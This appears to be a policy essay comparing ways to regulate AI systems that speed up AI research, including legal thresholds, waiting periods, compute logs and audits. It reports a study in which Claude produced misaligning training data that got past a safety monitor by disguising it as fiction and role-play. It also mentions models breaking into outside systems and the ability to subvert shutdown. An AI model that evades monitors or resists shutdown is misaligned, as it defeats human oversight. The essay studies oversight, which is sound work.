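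In October METR had reviewed another part of the same report, on the danger that models might pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It again guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. In both the October and November reviews, the private material was less reassuring than the public version. In October, examples withheld from the public led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

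Outside review therefore helps, but readers still can't check much of it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, particularly when the subject is how to speed up AI research, and METR was at least able to disclose that it had based its conclusions on redacted evidence. But a court or regulator enforcing a legal threshold would need to see the evidence itself. Governments already handle trade secrets in areas such as drug approval, so confidentiality is a reason to arrange secure access rather than to let developers assess themselves.

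### A ban on superintelligence

The broadest proposed law is a September 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

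The phrase about modification is meant to stop a developer from disabling a dangerous ability just before an inspection. The 2022 chip rule had a similar provision for chips that someone could reprogram to run faster. An engineer can find a chip's maximum speed, but nobody knows everything a model could do with extra training, better software tools or more computing time. If the weights are public, the developer also has to predict what strangers will do with them. The provision therefore adds a test of foreseeable results to what looks like a capability test, and the summary doesn't define "easily".

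It also doesn't specify which humans a system must match. If the standard is an average person, models already on sale might qualify, since they outperform most people at a wide range of written work. If the standard is the best expert in each field, a system could be extremely dangerous and still not qualify. The disempowerment test avoids this comparison, but testers can't safely run it and would have to infer the result from narrower abilities.

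The bill doesn't treat the ability to do AI research as a separate trigger. A system that was superhuman at improving AI and mediocre at everything else might fall outside both definitions until it had helped build a system that met them. The bill's other main provision would partly close this gap by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would stop most work on such a system, along with much harmless work.

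The penalties make vague wording more serious. People who tried to violate or get around the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But an AI developer may discover a model's abilities only after training it, whereas a nuclear engineer generally knows what the device is. Courts would probably require proof of some guilty mental state, as they did for drug paraphernalia, but that requirement would give developers a reason not to test their models too thoroughly.

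Supporters could reasonably answer that the agency would work out the details during the pause, with advice from a board of experts, so Congress wouldn't have to settle every threshold in advance. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. If superintelligence could end human control, it may be acceptable to delay some useful products while officials write a better definition. The argument is weaker if the agency takes years to agree on its rules, or if developers abroad continue. The bill would make an international ban a goal of American policy, but Congress can't guarantee one.

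### Thresholds for activities

The Institute for Progress (IFP), whose proposal would shift resources away from dangerous research, prefers thresholds for particular activities. It has not set them yet, but wants them based on an analysis of which activities are likely to pose severe risks. In the meantime, IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in capability.

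Under IFP's criteria, near-term measures should address only serious and irreversible harms, and should have few downsides or bring other benefits if the dangers turn out to be small. They should also avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse. These criteria would rule out a ban on new data centres, because it would block useful services along with risky research.

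An AI system's research activities can be easier to observe than its general intelligence. Epoch AI's task list groups research into phases such as designing experiments, writing code and running training, and OpenAI has used it to classify what its agents do. A rule might allow agents to repair crashed training runs but require safeguards before they choose which experiments to run. Such a rule is weak where activities overlap. An agent that restarts a failed run with different settings is both repairing the run and choosing a new experiment.

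There is some evidence that when a company restricts work on some of its models, most of that work can move to others. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI limited work on its Astra models to more secure research environments after early signs that they might have critical cybersecurity abilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%. Because those other classes had been using roughly three times as much computing power, their increase made up about 85% of the decrease, and the total fell only slightly.

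This result supports IFP's emphasis on where the resources go, and suggests that a restriction alone won't direct them to safety research. A company could comply with a threshold for its newest model and use the spare processors to improve an older one. The incentive would therefore have to specify acceptable uses, which would bring back the problem of deciding whether a project is really safety research.

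### Waiting before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a narrower restriction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company that develops a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

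The trigger combines a capability with a use, since a much stronger model could still do other work during the wait. The threshold is also relative, so it wouldn't become outdated as a fixed number does. But a developer could avoid it by advancing in small steps. Suppose "much stronger" meant ten points on a capability index. A developer could build three models, each four points better than the last, and gain twelve points without waiting. A drafter could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that completed a wait.

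"Helping to build" also needs a definition. A model that writes a training program is clearly helping, and one that summarises a meeting about the program arguably is too. Companies could also keep using the previous model during the wait, as OpenAI did when it restricted Astra. That would slow them down less, but the wait might still serve its purpose of giving people time to test the new model before it affects its successor.

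Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before using its own new frontier models for capabilities research. Even 90 days is not very long by the field's standards. At the rate reported in *TasteVal*, the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments would double in about 90 days.

David Sacks, by then an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they regulate. A large developer can leave a finished model idle for three months more easily than a start-up can, and its leader may welcome a rule that binds rivals who are catching up. But a wait that applies only to much stronger models at the frontier would burden the leading companies most, at least until smaller ones reached the same level.

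Another criticism is that delays achieve too little. Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate is for one company acting alone. A rule that covered every frontier developer could have a larger effect, but only if it included the foreign developers closest behind.

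### Whether lawmakers can write these rules yet

IFP considers policymakers poorly equipped to measure, understand and forecast the pace of automated research, and worries that a crisis would lead to badly designed laws. Several of its 23 recommendations therefore aim to gather information or build government expertise. One is to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

Representative Brad Sherman's bill, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, takes a similar approach. His office describes federal grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of monitoring AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-replication and goals of their own. The bill would not limit AI systems that build other AI systems. Some of these properties are even harder to measure than research ability, so it makes sense to fund the methods before writing a prohibition.

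One objection is that good measurements may arrive too late. METR needed eleven weeks and unusual access to assess one company, and its answer was still uncertain by a factor of more than two. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that automated research changes the field enough to justify targeted policy action whatever the outcome.

Lawmakers could act sooner by attaching lighter consequences to uncertain thresholds. OpenAI believes that it and other companies should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. A company wrongly covered by such a requirement would have to do some paperwork and might lose some trade secrets, whereas a mistake under the Sanders and Casar bill could close the company.

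### The European exemption for scientific research

The European Union's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach to capability thresholds. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, including their output, that are specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption depends on what a system was designed for and how it is used, with no upper limit on capability. An AI system that could run an entire AI laboratory might therefore be exempt, even though a simple program for sorting job applications is on the Act's high-risk list.

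The drafters wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid discouraging innovation. Without an exemption, a university group might have to meet product-safety rules before trying out an idea. The word "sole" keeps the exemption fairly narrow, so a company that uses one model both for research and in a commercial chatbot can't claim it for that model. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that a commercial laboratory uses only to develop its products, because the Act doesn't define "scientific research". The laboratory could say that improving a training method is science, and a regulator could answer that the purpose is to sell a better chatbot.

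The company may not need to win that argument, because Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service, though not tests in real-world conditions. The Act's duties for general-purpose models also apply mainly to models on the market, and its recitals exclude some purely internal uses. A company that sells a model whose training compute exceeds the Act's threshold must assess serious risks across the model's life, which can include the period before release. But a company could keep its strongest research model to itself and sell a weaker one that the stronger model helped to build, in which case the Act would cover the weaker model but might not cover the stronger one.

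## The tests applied to the same AI research projects

The European research exemption and the proposed American ban on superintelligence could treat the same laboratory in opposite ways. To compare the four tests fairly, it helps to apply them all to the same work. Suppose a law requires official review of any AI research project that could greatly speed up the development of stronger AI, or that could produce a model that acts against the people using it. Legislators could define the projects it covers in four ways:

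- A capability test covers every project that uses agents above a set level of AI research ability.
- A design test covers a project if its developers built its product for one of the two results.
- An intent test covers people who want one of those results or know that their work will bring it about.
- A foreseeable-result test covers a project if a careful specialist would expect one of those results.

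### Five projects

1. **Cheaper evaluations.** A company asks an agent to cut the cost of testing its models. The agent finds a method that also makes training much faster.
2. **The divided successor.** A company builds a much stronger model by splitting the work into several hundred small tasks.
3. **Harmful training data.** Researchers have a model write harmful training data to find out whether a safety screen will stop it.
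4. **The university project.** A small group rents agents to tune an existing small model so that it explains chemistry better to students.
5. **The mislabelled programme.** A company trains its models to be better at general problem-solving and calls the work safety research.

A sensible law would require review of the divided successor and the mislabelled programme before they start, and of the evaluation work once the agent makes its discovery. It would place no requirements on the university group and would let the harmful-data study go ahead with precautions.

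| Project | Capability test | Design test | Intent test | Foreseeable-result test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper evaluations | Covers it | Misses it | Misses it | Probably misses it until the discovery |
| Divided successor | Covers it, unless weaker agents do the tasks | Covers the whole but few of the tasks | Covers the planners, if someone can prove the plan | Covers the whole but few of the tasks |
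| Harmful training data | Covers it | Covers it | Depends on whether the immediate or the final aim counts | Covers it, if harm to a small test model counts |
| University project | Covers it | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Mislabelled programme | Covers it | Depends on whether officials examine the product or the paperwork | Covers it, but proof is hard | Covers it |

The capability test covers nearly everything because all five projects can use the same agents, so it does not help officials choose between them.

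### The discovery and the divided successor

In many evaluations, as in reinforcement learning, a model attempts a large number of problems and the developer grades the attempts. An agent that makes those attempts cheaper for testing may also make them cheaper for training. A specialist might have expected a small benefit to training, but probably not a large one. The company's records would truthfully show that it only wanted cheaper tests.

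Two current proposals would treat this project differently. Anthropic's 14-day wait bars the use of a new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). This is an intent test, so the agent could start on the evaluations immediately. Under the longer wait that Dario Amodei wants in legislation, companies could not use the new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A company could read "to enhance" as a purpose too, but a regulator could reasonably say that the company breaks the rule when it uses the agent's method in its next training run.

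For the divided successor, the law has to define what counts as one project, because tasks such as repairing a crashed run or sorting programming problems look harmless in isolation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all the computing power they use. The log would record each research job's owner, code and data, and link the job to the agent that started it and to any jobs or agents it started. An auditor could follow these links from several hundred small tasks back to one planning agent. The auditor would lose the trail if an employee copied a result into a new job by hand, or if another company did some of the tasks.

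### Harmful data written for a safety test

The harmful-data project is based on a real study at Anthropic. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude to produce training data that would leave a small research model misaligned. The data also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its real training data, and Claude could practise against that monitor. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The team never deployed the resulting models, and it thinks examples of such data could help developers test and improve their monitors.

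The immediate aim was to create a misaligned model and defeat a safety check, and the final aim was to improve the check. An intent test gives opposite results depending on which aim an official considers, just as it does for a biologist who grows drug-resistant viruses to protect patients.

The chemical treaty's check on types and quantities would count in the researchers' favor, because a small, undeployed model fits their stated purpose. But the check may become less useful. Balcells Obeso and colleagues want safety testing in which more computing power gives more confidence. If they succeed, honest laboratories will have good reason to produce large amounts of harmful data, so a large stockpile will no longer look suspicious.

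### A small model and a misleading label

The university project uses very little computing power. If the group tunes a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, the usual estimate gives

6 × 7 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

One H100-class chip running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in about three hours. The total compute is roughly 24 million times smaller than the 10^26-operation threshold in California's law. The capability test still covers the group because the group has rented a strong agent.

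Results from small experiments can still apply to larger models. In another study, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train common alignment failures out of a model. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. The university group is much less likely than a frontier company to find something important, but exempting it completely would mean assuming that it can't.

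A foreseeable-result test helps with the mislabelled programme because it doesn't depend on what the company calls the work. Someone still has to predict the work's effects, and several recent proposals are meant to make this easier. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. They point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but they exclude some activities, partly so that companies can use their remaining computing power for safety. If officials found the distinctions too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exclusion for narrow safety work.

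Without the exclusion, the company would gain nothing from a false safety label. But the harmful-data study would have to share a limited allowance with ordinary model training.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests another solution. A company would have to use a minimum share of its computing power, such as 25%, for safety research and publish all the resulting code and outputs, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check publication instead of deciding what counts as safety. A company that hid a capability programme in this category would be giving its best training methods to its rivals, which is a strong deterrent. But the rule suits the harmful-data study badly, because publishing everything would release a collection of examples that get past a monitor. The study would need an exception, which the mislabelled programme could then claim too.

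The overlap between safety and capability also affects how early a government can commit to a rule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to study fixing the share of computing power for safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work. In the model, committing this early has little downside unless safety research also advances capability.

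### How many projects each rule would hold

A short calculation shows what a release adds to a broad capability test. **All the figures in it are invented.** Suppose companies and universities propose 10,000 AI research projects in a year, and 20 of them are dangerous. The capability test flags 95% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones:

dangerous projects flagged = 20 × 0.95 = 19

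harmless projects flagged = 9,980 × 0.10 = 998

Adding a rule that releases flagged projects with a harmless purpose would release 80% of the flagged harmless projects, leaving about 200 still flagged. It would also release some dangerous projects whose owners falsely claim a harmless purpose.

| Rule | Dangerous projects held | Harmless projects held | Dangerous share of those held |
|---|---|---|---|
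| Capability test alone | 19 | 998 | 1 in 54 |
| With a release, when false claims free 25% of the dangerous projects | 14 | 200 | 1 in 15 |
| With a release, when false claims free 75% of the dangerous projects | 5 | 200 | 1 in 43 |

If few false claims succeed, the release is worthwhile because it spares about 800 harmless projects and lets through about five dangerous ones. If most false claims succeed, it spares the same number of harmless projects but lets through 14 of the 19 dangerous ones. At a success rate of 80%, dangerous and harmless projects would get through equally often, so the release would be no better than choosing projects at random.

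Officials might not notice whether 25% or 75% of false claims succeed. They would hold about 214 projects in the first case and about 204 in the second, and that difference could easily be due to chance. To find out how many false claims succeed, they would have to audit projects they had already released.

If 75% of false claims succeeded and auditors checked a quarter of the released projects, they would carry out about 203 audits and find three or four dangerous projects, assuming they always recognised them. The biology policy lets its board audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations, including those for projects that nobody had flagged. The equivalent here would be about 2,450 audits, which would find roughly the same number of dangerous projects. Audits are therefore much more efficient when they focus on projects that needed a release.

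One search suggests that officials might manage a large number of false alarms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after its models broke into outside systems. A broad first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set that also had internet access.

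AI reviewers can therefore make a broad first stage practical. But Anthropic was reviewing past events, so no researcher was waiting for permission. It is also easier to find a web address in a transcript than to identify a purpose.

The calculation treats all dangerous projects as equally harmful, though one dangerous successor model might do more harm than the other 19 dangerous projects together. It also assumes that a project is dangerous or harmless from the start, but the cheaper-evaluations project would have been among the 9,980 harmless ones on the day the company applied for review.

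### A combined rule

No single test handles all five projects well, so a drafter might combine them:

- A broad capability test flags projects that use strong agents.
- A release frees projects with a harmless purpose, if records made at the time support the claim.
- Researchers must stop and report if they get a surprising result that the law would have covered.
- A catch-all requires permission for any work that a person knows is for a harmful use, even if the project is unflagged or has a release.

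American biology policy already has a duty to stop like the one in this rule, and export law already has a catch-all. The rule's release resembles the releases from "specially designed" status that depend on development records. Each project exposes a weakness in some part of the rule.

| Project | Part that fails | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper evaluations | The release, because honest records show a harmless purpose | The duty to stop |
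| Divided successor | The capability test, if weaker agents do the tasks | Linked logs, and the catch-all for managers who know the plan |
| Harmful training data | The duty to stop, because the harmful result is no surprise | Conditions attached to the release |
| University project | The capability test, because it holds up harmless work | A minimum amount of computing power |
| Mislabelled programme | The release, if the company writes misleading records | Audits of code and computing use |

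The duty to stop may work better for AI companies than for biologists, who can avoid unwelcome results by not testing for them. An AI company has a strong commercial reason to measure how fast its training runs, so it could not easily claim to have overlooked a large speed-up. But the company would have to stop quickly. The biology policy allows 24 hours to notify officials of possible banned research, and in that time an agent could copy its new method into many other jobs. The company would need to give its agents the same duty, so that they pause before using such a method elsewhere. Even if they paused, the company's employees would still know how the method works.

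The release for the harmful-data study should come with conditions on where the data goes. The researchers could keep it in a restricted system and use it only on small models that they will not deploy. If a researcher passed the data to someone who planned to corrupt a commercial model, the catch-all would apply only if the researcher knew of the plan.

The mislabelled programme is the hardest case because the company controls most of the evidence. Dean and Larsen suggest that a company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it has classed as non-capability work, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computing power each uses. They imagine a new disclosure every two weeks. A mislabelled programme that used 10% of the computing power in this class would have about a 96% chance of appearing in any one disclosure, and one that used 1% would have about a 26% chance. Readers would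 still see only the company's description, so an auditor would have to compare it with the code.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not work against companies determined to evade it. They argue that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If this means 6% of all a company's computing power, it is still a lot, since research classed as non-capability work uses only 4% in their example disclosure.

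Dean and Larsen warn that records can also become misleading without anyone deciding to lie, because staff under pressure to meet a target may put work in the convenient category. They recommend making the disclosure part of the safety framework that California requires, and later moving it to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. Executives would then have a personal reason to check the categories.

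### The cost to small groups

A frontier company can assign lawyers and engineers to record-keeping, while a university group may have only a professor and two students. If each of the 998 harmless projects in the invented example needed two days of paperwork, the total would be about 2,000 working days a year, and the smallest groups would find it hardest to spare the time.

The simplest remedy is to exempt projects that use less than a fixed amount of computing power. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that need little computing as negligible, which makes sense if the aim is to slow overall progress. Drafters concerned about individual discoveries should be more careful, since a method found on a small model may work on a larger one. They could exempt small groups from prior review and record-keeping but still require them to report surprising results. A company could try to exploit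 the exemption by splitting its work, so the limit would have to apply to the total computing power of the company and its affiliates.

A release that depends on records can also burden honest people who haven't kept them, as sellers of old aircraft parts have found. Automatic logs reduce this problem for AI research if universities can get the logs from the companies whose agents they rent.

### Who may read the logs

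The logs that support a release would contain a company's most valuable methods, so companies will resist publishing them. The problem is milder under the biology policy, which lets funding agencies treat reports of privately funded research as proprietary business information where appropriate. AI logs may also include customers' private conversations. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would not log the content of conversations it has promised customers not to keep. This protects privacy but leaves auditors with less evidence about part of the computing power.

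Letting only auditors see the evidence protects trade secrets but makes it hard for anyone else to check the auditors. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from for their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but a less cooperative company could have used those rights.

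Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. They could read logs that would be unsafe to publish. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussions of auditing are ahead of the science, since companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about risk that an outsider could prove or disprove. She thinks safety standards can't develop if everyone depends on opaque judgement. Her objection applies less to the simplest parts of the combined rule, because an auditor can check how many chip-hours a project used and which agent started it without a settled science of AI risk. Deciding whether a surprising result is dangerous takes much more judgement.

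### Official discretion

Someone also has to decide whether a record is good enough to allow a release. After the June order against Anthropic, companies have reason to fear decisions made in private. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't block a model through arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block models, but thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because risk assessment is still so undeveloped.

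Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, fears the opposite, that officials will be too lenient. He criticises plans that require a company to convince outside auditors that its model is safe. He argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a dangerously capable model, and that there will be strong pressure to approve it anyway. Companies might then continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". A release has the same weakness, and the mislabelled programme is the project most likely to benefit from it.

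Clear categories would limit both kinds of abuse. Officials could also publish worked examples, give written reasons for each refusal, and allow appeals. The biology policy requires its review board to publish an annual report on its recommendations, without sensitive details, and an AI regulator could do the same. Experts would still disagree on hard cases, as the split among the specialists who judged virus experiments suggests.

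### Work moving abroad

A company could also move its work to a country without such a rule. The biology policy addresses this by restricting federal funding. Agencies may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, and they may fund potentially threatening research in countries with inadequate oversight only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to manage it. Frontier AI companies don't depend on federal grants, so a government would have to control something else, such as access to its market or to American chips.

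Moving staff and chips abroad is slow and visible, but sending some tasks to an outside data centre is much easier. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can get around almost any limit on AI research by using unmonitored computing power. The company behind the divided successor could run its most revealing tasks on rented foreign chips, so that only the rest appeared in its own logs. The rule would therefore have to cover rented computing power wherever it is, and auditors would need to examine payments as well as logs.

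An American rule can't compel foreign rivals to slow down, but Lifland and colleagues point out that it would slow Chinese companies somewhat, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. That helps only while American companies are ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. A log that both governments trusted would have to satisfy inspectors from a rival state, and companies would have even stronger reasons to keep its contents secret.
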